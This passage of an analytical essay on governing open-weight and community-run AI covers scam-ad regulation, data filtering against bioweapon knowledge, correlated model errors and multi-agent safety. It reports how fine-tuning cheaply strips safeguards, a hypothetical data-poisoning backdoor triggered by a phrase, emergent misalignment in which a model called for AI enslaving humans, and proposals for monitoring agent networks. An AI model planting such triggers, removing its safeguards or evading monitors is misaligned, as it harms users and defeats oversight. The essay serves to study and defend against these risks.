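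A Reuters reporter later tested the system by placing a dubious investment advertisement. As the Taipei Times reported, Meta would not let the reporter target Taiwan or Singapore, which required verification. The reporter could still target the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil, and Meta's tools suggested that India and Brazil would be cheap.

Within Taiwan, cities shared the monitoring with the public and the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the ministry imposed the fines. The Taipei Times reported that Taipei's city government told Meta about 1,763 violations in less than a month, and that the ministry fined the company NT$2.5 million (about $82,000) for failing to remove advertisements within 24 hours in two cases.

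Opposition legislators in Taiwan do not share Tang's view that the problem is "all but solved", according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. They pointed to fraud losses of NT$164.3 billion (about $5.4 billion) over two years, said nine in ten scam advertisements appeared on Meta's platforms, and complained that the ministry's fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case. The losses cover all kinds of fraud, so they could stay high even if fake investment advertisements had become rare.

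Taiwan's threat of fines changed Meta's conduct there but gave it little reason to change elsewhere. According to the documents in Carrier Management, Meta could have introduced universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. It estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. It decided to accept universal verification only where the law required it.

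Governments elsewhere had trouble seeing the problem. Japanese officials judged Meta by searching for well-known scams in its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which names and words the officials used, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. Meta says this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. But it started with the ones officials were most likely to find, so they could learn little about the rest from a clean search. Meta later used the same tactic in the United States, Europe, India and other markets.

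In Hong Kong, Meta helped financial regulators draft a voluntary charter instead of binding rules. One of its lobbyists boasted that the final text contained no new commitments. The regulators pointed out that they had no authority to impose verification. When responsibility is split, the people who know about the fraud often lack the authority to order what would stop it.

### Did other countries follow Taiwan?

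In a briefing for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's staff warned that if verification in one country made fraud worse in others, regulators in those countries would probably act too. Good rules could then spread as fraud moved, because each newly affected country would copy the one that had solved the problem.

Other countries have since adopted similar rules. Thailand has required social media platforms to verify every advertiser since 1 November 2026, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Mandates Advertiser Identity Verification for Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains. Foreigners who want to reach Thai users must submit a passport or company documents, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand mandates biometric IDV for all social media advertisers to curb scams*. Singapore already required some verification, but in August 2026 its police announced a stricter code under which Facebook, Instagram and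 TikTok must check advertisers against government records by 31 January 2027 or risk a fine of up to S$1 million. The three platforms accounted for about 30 per cent of Singapore's scam cases in 2025, according to Chee's *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (2026).

Both countries justified their rules by fraud at home, and there is no good evidence that advertisements displaced from Taiwan prompted either of them. They may have learned from Taiwan's example, or they may have had the same problem and chosen an obvious remedy. Either way, the response was slow. Taiwan's general duty to verify advertisers began in January 2025 and Thailand's came 22 months later. In the meantime, fraudsters could use every other open market.

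Larger authorities are now involved too. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act in its handling of scam advertisements. AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta could face a large fine if it doesn't overhaul its system. The Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements", according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

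Meta has also moved towards wider verification without a worldwide law. Meta (2026) announced in March that it wanted 90 per cent of its advertising revenue to come from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent, and the rest from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. That is real progress, but the unverified tenth is large enough to include all of Meta's high-risk scam advertisements if the company misjudges which businesses are low-risk. A tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $16 billion, and Reuters had reported that the scam advertisements Meta considered high-risk earned it up to $7 billion a year.

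Despite these delays, the fraud was relatively easy to contain because one company decided where the advertisements ran. That company could have stopped the displacement by applying Taiwan's rule everywhere. A company that serves a model from its own computers can likewise apply one country's safeguards to all its customers. No company has that control over open weights, so the displacement rate for serious misuse could be close to 100 per cent.

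### Would a single regulator have done better?

A single regulator removes some of these problems. A lender can't shop for a supervisor if there is only one, and a company can't meet a strict rule in one country by moving the harm to another if the same rule applies in both. It is also easier to know whom to blame. But in banking and nuclear power, some central regulators had all the authority they needed and did not use it.

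From 1994, the Federal Reserve had the power to ban unfair mortgage practices by any lender in the United States, whoever supervised it. It issued comprehensive rules only in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called this a "pivotal failure". A rule in 2004 would have done much more good than stopping Countrywide from switching to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007.

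Britain had gone further and put nearly all its financial firms under one body, the Financial Services Authority. In September 2007, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, to withdraw their savings. The authority's own review the following year found that it had given the bank too little attention and too few staff. Supervision had been lenient even though the bank had not shopped around for a regulator.

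The American nuclear regulator also made a serious mistake at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning never reached Three Mile Island. In late 2001 its staff suspected that parts of the reactor lid might be cracked and prepared to order a shutdown by the end of the year, but then let the company wait until February. Inspectors later found that acid had eaten a hole through the lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The regulator's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the delay. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either, so a second set of inspectors does not guarantee safety, especially if both sets rely on information from the plant's operator.

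A central authority can also suppress a warning more completely. The Soviet government owned the Chernobyl reactor, regulated it and controlled the news. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the government told other countries nothing for two days. The alarm came from Sweden, where monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Governments then agreed on a treaty that requires early notification of nuclear accidents, and in 1989 the world's nuclear operators formed an international association modelled partly on INPO.

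These cases, like the arithmetic of many holders, support having many monitors rather than many authorities that can each grant permission, as long as at least one monitor is independent of the organisation it watches. Washington Mutual's insurer might have caught the bank's problems sooner if it could have inspected the bank freely, but a sixth or seventh federal supervisor would only have given lenders another supervisor to choose from. Where several authorities did grant permission, the arrangement worked better when each had to meet a minimum standard that someone else could enforce.

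Slow warning may be the hardest of these failures to avoid with AI. Sweden detected radioactive dust from Chernobyl before it heard about the accident, and doctors in Yugoslavia eventually recognised the smallpox rash. When somebody copies a model's weights or removes its safeguards, neighbouring communities see no such sign. They would have to hear about it from the community that lost control of the model, which might not know or might be embarrassed to admit it.

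## Whether narrow models stay narrow and capabilities stay put

An AI model's abilities can spread beyond the task or the people its makers intended. Someone can modify the model to do more, copy it, or train another model to imitate it. Neighbouring communities that can't see this happening have to rely on the model's limits lasting. Some narrow models are dangerous even if their abilities never spread, because the one field they cover is dangerous.

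### What a kami runs on

Tang argues against one giant model for everything and wants developers to "train specific models for translation, summarization". The kami, or AI assistant, that Tang uses is more general than those models. In Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Tang describes how it turns an idea into working code overnight. Tang says the software is open source, runs on a MacBook Pro and is "frontier class". An assistant like that needs a general model, which could also help somebody attack software, so only the assistant's permissions are narrow.

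Replacing the language model inside a kami can also make it more capable while its permissions stay the same. Suppose the county historical society in Stanger's example gives its kami a three-year charter and installs the best laptop-sized model every year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the world's best within a year or less. If that continues, in the charter's third year the kami would run on a model about as good as the world's best had been in the second year, but the charter would still mention only deeds, newspapers and recorded memories.

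Palisade Research showed that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove limits on what the model is permitted to do. Such limits can still work in a library's reading room, because the staff control the computer.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

The surest way to make a model narrow is to train it only on its own field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a model on East African farmers' phones that diagnoses disease from a picture of a cassava leaf. These models have no hidden knowledge of virology for an attacker to recover. But they can't help someone with a housing form, and a model that can do that has usually been trained on a large part of the internet.

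Developers have mostly tried to deal with the dangerous parts of that material after training. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge, but the effect rarely lasts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier studies that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. This is a problem for a community that starts from somebody else's base model, because the developer has already decided what the model learned.

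Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents that might help with biological weapons. They used an existing AI model to list suspicious terms. Any document containing at least two of them was either removed immediately or sent to a second program that checked it more closely and decided whether to remove it. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents, and filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

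The result was hard to check because the standard test gives four possible answers to each question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest scored 46 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. They removed the questions that other models could guess without reading them, and also used a version in which the model never saw the four answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering had not measurably reduced their general knowledge, including school and college biology.

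O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The researchers admit that this large improvement is still small in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Another group later put the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100.

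The cost of suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless research collection that, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore mostly protects against people who lack expertise. This is useful because a model that supplies expertise is most dangerous when used by people who have none.

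Newer methods may last longer. Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents made it only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models cause more concern. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed medical knowledge while the model was still learning everything else. Restoring it then took over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. This result is for a model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than those people use for serious work.

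Other methods are meant to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then offer the reduced version to everybody and the full version to trusted users, which would suit the identity checks in Stanger's plan.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions the usual explanation for why filtering lasts. It re-examines the models from *Deep Ignorance* and finds that rewriting a model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged, could reverse the order in which the models recovered under one kind of attack. Some of the measured resistance may therefore come from how a model stores its knowledge, so a developer can't assume that a model is hard to retrain just because the filter was thorough.

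A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. They note that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model, so this weakness may matter less than it seems.

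The same weakness can also be useful to a community. A clinic could run a model that had learned no virology and give it a reference library for the conditions it treats. With the library, the model would be a useful assistant, but a thief who took only the weights would gain little. The clinic can't make such a model itself, so it has to find a developer who filtered the base model's training data, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that researchers still don't know which training material leads to which abilities.

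### When training for one task changes others

Fine-tuning a model for local use can weaken its safeguards even if nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues retrained some of their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as an organisation might train a model on its own documents. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the forbidden subject afterwards, but the models that relied on a safeguard added after training soon regained it. A fishing cooperative that fine-tuned such a model on catch records might weaken its safeguard in the same way without noticing.

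Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on the same code did not change in this way when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code to teach a security class, which suggests that the apparent deceit mattered more than the code.

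Filtering might not prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness, which don't depend on any particular fact. They also added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further, but the models often did better on the test.

Community tests would probably miss changes like these. A fishing cooperative would test whether its model still gave the right catch limits, but would have little reason to ask it about viruses or the enslavement of humanity. A shared testing laboratory could check for such changes after each round of fine-tuning. Without one, if a thousand well-meaning communities each adapted the same safe base model, some of the resulting models could be unsafe.

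### Small models for biology

Tang expects a model for Hakka or chip design to be too limited to produce a virus by accident. A small model trained only on proteins is just as limited but much more worrying.

Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, by guessing hidden parts. They can then predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps people design drugs and enzymes. Similar predictions might also help somebody design a more dangerous pathogen. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that developers typically publish the weights of specialised biological models, and that the models are small, which makes them easy to train, share and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools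 in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

Where developers do take precautions, they usually filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. To test how well filtering works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

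The filter made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved considerably at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only about 36 per cent as much, although that estimate is rough. Most of the protection came from one family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference.

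Further training restored nearly all the performance that the protein models had lost through filtering, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Somebody would still need the right data and the skill to use it, but many biologists have both. Filtering a protein model seems to me worth doing because it costs little and inconveniences careless or unskilled people, but it can't be the main reason for thinking that an open model is safe.

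Rules that identify dangerous models by their size would miss these models. The largest model in the experiment took about 6 × 10^21 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. EU law presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, nearly two thousand times as many. That presumption also covers only general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply to a protein model of any size.

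Someone with a protein model is still far from having a weapon, because they must understand the results and then make the pathogen, though a general model might help with some of this. Most people who use such models are looking for treatments. Scientific bodies, rather than a town council, could help decide who needs an unfiltered version, as the middle position proposes.

### Copying and imitation

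A model's weights are a file that can be copied. The best open model in early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Stored at half a byte per parameter, a common way to shrink a model, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which a fast office connection could copy in three or four hours. A model that fits on a laptop would take a minute or two over the same connection.

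A model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to give similar ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large R1 model, to train six smaller models that other companies had released. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, but it beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but anyone who can put enough questions to a competitor's model can attempt the same. Epoch AI has named distillation as one way open-model companies might keep up with the leaders.

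A model trained to imitate another learns mainly what is in the other model's answers. If a company's model refuses to discuss pathogens, an imitator won't learn much about them from its answers. But the imitator may learn to reason better about everything else, and its developer can leave out the refusals.

Several groups have measured how long the best closed models stay ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. Epoch AI uses its own index and tracks cybersecurity separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks cybersecurity, in *How Far Behind the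 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Comparison | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model overall, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best American open model, same day | Raschka | 177 days |
| Leading open models overall, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Best open model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
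| Leading open models in cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests and models, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. All these figures leave out companies' unreleased models, so the true gap is probably longer.

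The best abilities take longer than the three-month lag to reach ordinary laptops. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of more than ninety laptops of the kind that Tang says can run a kami. Most people who want to use it must rent computers or pay a company to run it for them, and those companies could refuse suspicious customers. The lag for a home computer is closer to the year that Epoch AI measured in 2025. After that, people can run models with those abilities at home, where no company can refuse them.

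AISI notes that open models' lag gives defenders time to prepare, and half a year is long enough to find and repair many flaws in software. Tom Uren therefore went too far when he argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open models had overtaken the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos. The extra time is less useful, though, if the repairs don't reach people. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Half a year would help even less against a new pathogen, because the human immune system can't be patched the way software can.

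### What people do with open models

Criminals already use open models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine software designed for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run.

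The resellers in that quotation provide access to closed models, so keeping weights secret hasn't stopped criminals from using them. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used each kind of model. It did say that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, that their agents were noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So far this is large-scale misuse rather than catastrophe. A town can do more against these attacks by updating its software and removing forgotten passwords than by giving up its own model.

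A company that runs a closed model can at least cut off resellers it finds and keep improving its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help to develop attacks on software, but that it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models.

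Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Defenders may need to ask a model how an attack works, and a closed model that refuses to answer is little help. It is uncertain whether this benefit offsets the harm. One of the NCSC's technical chiefs recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

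The clearest evidence of harm from small, specialised models comes from images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the descriptions of thousands of downloadable variants of two open image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Hugging Face and Civitai. People had fine-tuned many of them to depict one particular person. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counts nearly 35,000 of these single-person variants, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Each downloaded copy can make any number of pictures. The security association ASIS International, in its account of the study, reports that 96 per cent of the variants targeted women.

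The count shows that narrowness has little to do with safety. A model that can draw only one woman is about as narrow as a model can be, and its narrowness makes it harmful to her. The count doesn't measure how many pictures people made or how many were sexual, though many of the variants' descriptions made a sexual purpose clear.

It also shows a problem with letting the users of a model decide what it may do. Civitai's members shared, rated and improved one another's models, but most of the women in the pictures were not members and had no say. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Within two months users had moved copies elsewhere, and the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. These files could go to any site that would host them, whereas the scam advertisements that left Taiwan stayed on Meta's platforms.

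### Where communities make a difference

Community-run models probably do little to cause the release of powerful weights. Moonshot, for example, had commercial reasons to release the weights of Kimi K3. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that demand for the model overwhelmed the company's computers within three days of its launch in July, and that publishing the weights would let other firms run it on theirs. Releasing them could also help Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private. Moonshot would still have had these reasons if every town and library refused to use open models.

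Communities could have more influence over which base models developers make. A network of libraries with the billion dollars that Stanger hopes to raise could insist on a model with filtered training data, an independent test of how well the filtering's effect lasts, and a separate version for researchers. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1 per cent to the computing, so a developer could realistically agree. An attacker would choose another model, but the communities would stop adding to the demand for unfiltered ones, and their own fine-tuning would be less likely to bring back dangerous knowledge by accident.

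Community-run models could also make some leaks worse. A town might fine-tune a model on the plans of its waterworks, or on a list of faults its engineers haven't repaired. A copy of that model would give an attacker information that no public model contains. The town has an incentive to prevent such a leak, because its own residents would suffer most. It can reduce the danger by keeping these documents in a separate, locked collection instead of training the model on them.

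Letting users take their data elsewhere creates a smaller risk, because records of conversations with a strong model can be used to train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation. One person's history is of little use for this, but a federation that pooled the histories of a million users could have enough to train a respectable imitation. Depending on what the conversations were about, that could be a leak of capabilities or a fair way to escape a monopoly.

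Privacy has a bigger drawback. Under Tang's proposal, people without a powerful laptop would reach their kami through a company that keeps no data. The company could still refuse individual dangerous requests, but it could not notice that one customer had asked for help with several steps of the same attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists monitoring models after release as an unsolved problem. A library that kept its own logs and had somebody read them would restore some of this monitoring, but only for the people who used the library.

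## How many separate models can fail together

If a network of libraries required its members to use one carefully filtered base model, they would all gain the same protection but also share the model's mistakes. Tang expects many local models to be more resilient than one dominant system, but that depends on how much the models differ and how they interact, because models that are harmless alone may cause harm together.

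### What local versions inherit

Suppose a thousand towns each adapt one of five base models, with about 200 towns using each. One town trains its version on bus timetables and another on planning law, but fine-tuning usually leaves most of what the base model learned in place. For faults that come from the base model, the thousand versions are therefore only about as diverse as five. If one base model confuses two drugs with similar names, the 200 or so versions adapted from it probably will too.

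The towns' models may inherit weaknesses in the same way. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past one version's safeguards can try it on the other 199. If the base model has open weights, he can also test prompts on his own copy, where no town will notice his failed attempts.

A hidden fault is harder to deal with, because ordinary tests don't reveal it. Someone tampering with the training data might teach a base model to ignore its rules whenever a message contained a certain phrase. Local versions could keep this backdoor, and a town that never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. Whoever planted it could then use it against every town on the same day.

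### Different companies, similar mistakes

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different such models are. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

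Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a real pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, random choice would produce agreement 13 per cent of the time, and real pairs averaged 42 per cent.

These comparisons overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree on them more often than chance predicts. But the reason the models agree hardly matters to anyone who wants a second opinion. If a clinic ran two models and investigated only when their answers differed, it would miss 60 per cent of the cases in which both were wrong, assuming its questions were like Helm's.

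Closely related models are much worse as a second opinion. Meta apparently built a Llama model that can read images from a text-only Llama model. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9 per cent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. On this test, a town that bought both for safety would have had practically one model.

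*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about real events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which three different companies made, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging a thousand such forecasters would remove only about a fifth of the variance in their errors. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. When an election produces an upset nobody could have foreseen, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers during training.

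### Which kinds of diversity help

Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. Sharing an architecture, the general design of the network, added about 8 points, and models of similar size also agreed more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only about 2 points.

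Accuracy mattered more on Helm. By the same estimates, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the questions they both missed if both had average accuracy, and on about 74 per cent if each was one standard deviation better than average. This may be partly because good models mostly miss hard questions, where one wrong answer is especially plausible. A community can't get much independence by buying the best model from each company, and it would be foolish to buy a worse model just because its mistakes differ more from those of other models.

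A simulation of hiring shows that using different models is still much better than using one. Kim and colleagues used models to rank real CVs for the same job, and each of 20 simulated employers interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 per cent would get none. When every employer used a different model, the figure was about 20 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but the result suggests that separate models remove much of the risk of relying on a single one, though far more risk remains than if their rankings were unrelated.

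The models were also biased judges of one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any mistake it would have made too. A laboratory that tested models for hundreds of communities would therefore need to mark them against answers that people had checked.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three reasons why rival companies' models make similar mistakes: they learn from much of the same internet text, they are then trained with similar human feedback, and their designs are similar. If shared training data is the main reason, fine-tuning these models on local documents won't help much. A speech model for te reo Māori whose makers collected their own recordings should make more distinctive mistakes. For many tasks, though, the cheapest independent check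 is something other than a language model. A clinic could use a short program to confirm that every number in a patient's instructions also appears in the translation, and ask a pharmacist to read the rest. Both will make mistakes too, but probably not the same ones as the model.

### Limited agents that form a general one

Models with very different abilities can create another kind of risk, because they can do together what none could do alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with different abilities rather than as one model. An agent is an AI system that can use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Drexler had already expected very advanced AI to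 consist of many services, and Tomašev and colleagues ask how to keep such a collection safe.

In the paper's example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results.

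A single good agent could probably write that report today, so the example illustrates the mechanism better than it describes what agents lack. Dividing work still makes economic sense because a specialist is often cheaper than the most capable model. Common technical standards also increasingly let agents find one another and exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork AGI could develop slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better way of assigning tasks to existing agents. A patchwork AGI could also hire people for physical work.

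This is a problem for a plan that makes AI safe by limiting each system. The town that ran Agent C could truthfully report that its agent had only ever read company filings. Similarly, if another agent could call on all of Civic AI's specialised cancer systems, the limits on each system would not limit what they did together.

People can also do harm by combining answers from several models. A fraudster might ask one community's model to translate a polite letter, a second to explain how a bank words its notices, and a third to list local clubs for pensioners. Each model would meet its own community's standards, and each community's log would show one ordinary request. Testing every model separately can't rule this out, because the harm comes from the combination.

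A patchwork AGI would have no launch date and no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems their members can't solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest looking for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. To notice either sign, somebody would have to see the traffic between many owners' agents, which no town's own logs would show.

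They propose four layers of protection. The first is a set of market rules. Agents would deal with one another inside a partly closed network, under identities tied to their legal owners, and would lose a deposit if they did harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that looked abnormal, as they do on some stock exchanges. The second layer would set minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and obeying an authorised person's order to stop. In the third, independent overseers would watch the whole network, and the agents wouldn't know exactly what would trigger an intervention. The fourth is external regulation, including liability, insurance, international agreements and limits on how much computing power one group of agents could accumulate.

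Tomašev and colleagues think that such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record what agents send one another more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one model. The argument is reasonable, but most of these measures have no working version yet. The layers could also miss the same problems, for instance if the monitoring software runs on the same base model as the agents. Whoever runs the identity register and the circuit breakers would have great power over everyone else's agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a government, a company or the patchwork itself might capture these controls, and they leave that problem open.

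### AI agents in Ostrom's position

Researchers have also given groups of AI agents the problem Ostrom's fishers faced. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Those models are now old, and they cooperated more when they were told what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

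Later experiments come closer to testing Ostrom's principles. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, did not tell their agents how catches affected the fish stock, so the agents had to learn it from experience. Agents in some groups could vote on a shared fishing rule, while those in others could learn from neighbours who were doing well. Each run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

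Groups that could neither learn from successful neighbours nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from neighbours lasted 18, perhaps because the neighbour with the biggest catch is often overfishing. Those that could only vote lasted 27, or 38 if their agents had started out selfish. This supports Ostrom's principle that users should be able to help change their rules. Voting alone didn't work for every model, however. Groups of GPT-4o agents lasted only 17 rounds with it.

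Gupta and colleagues also tested punishment, and cooperation collapsed soon after they removed it. But the agents in that test followed simple programmed rules and were not language models, so the result provides little evidence about whether communities' AI agents would restrain one another.

Gupta and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to arrive at similar norms, and that telling the agents to be altruistic or selfish made less difference. A town that writes careful instructions for its agent may therefore have less influence over how the agent treats the neighbours than the company that trained the base model does.

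In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. Any agent could propose a law, written as a short program, that might limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tested each program on a copy of the fishery, and the agents then voted on it. Rehm ran each version of the experiment 40 times, using eight models from four companies.

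| State of the fishery | Arrangement | Runs, out of 40, that finished with nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | No laws | 21 |
| Plenty for five | Laws by majority vote | 30 |
| Declines until it can barely feed five | No laws | 2 |
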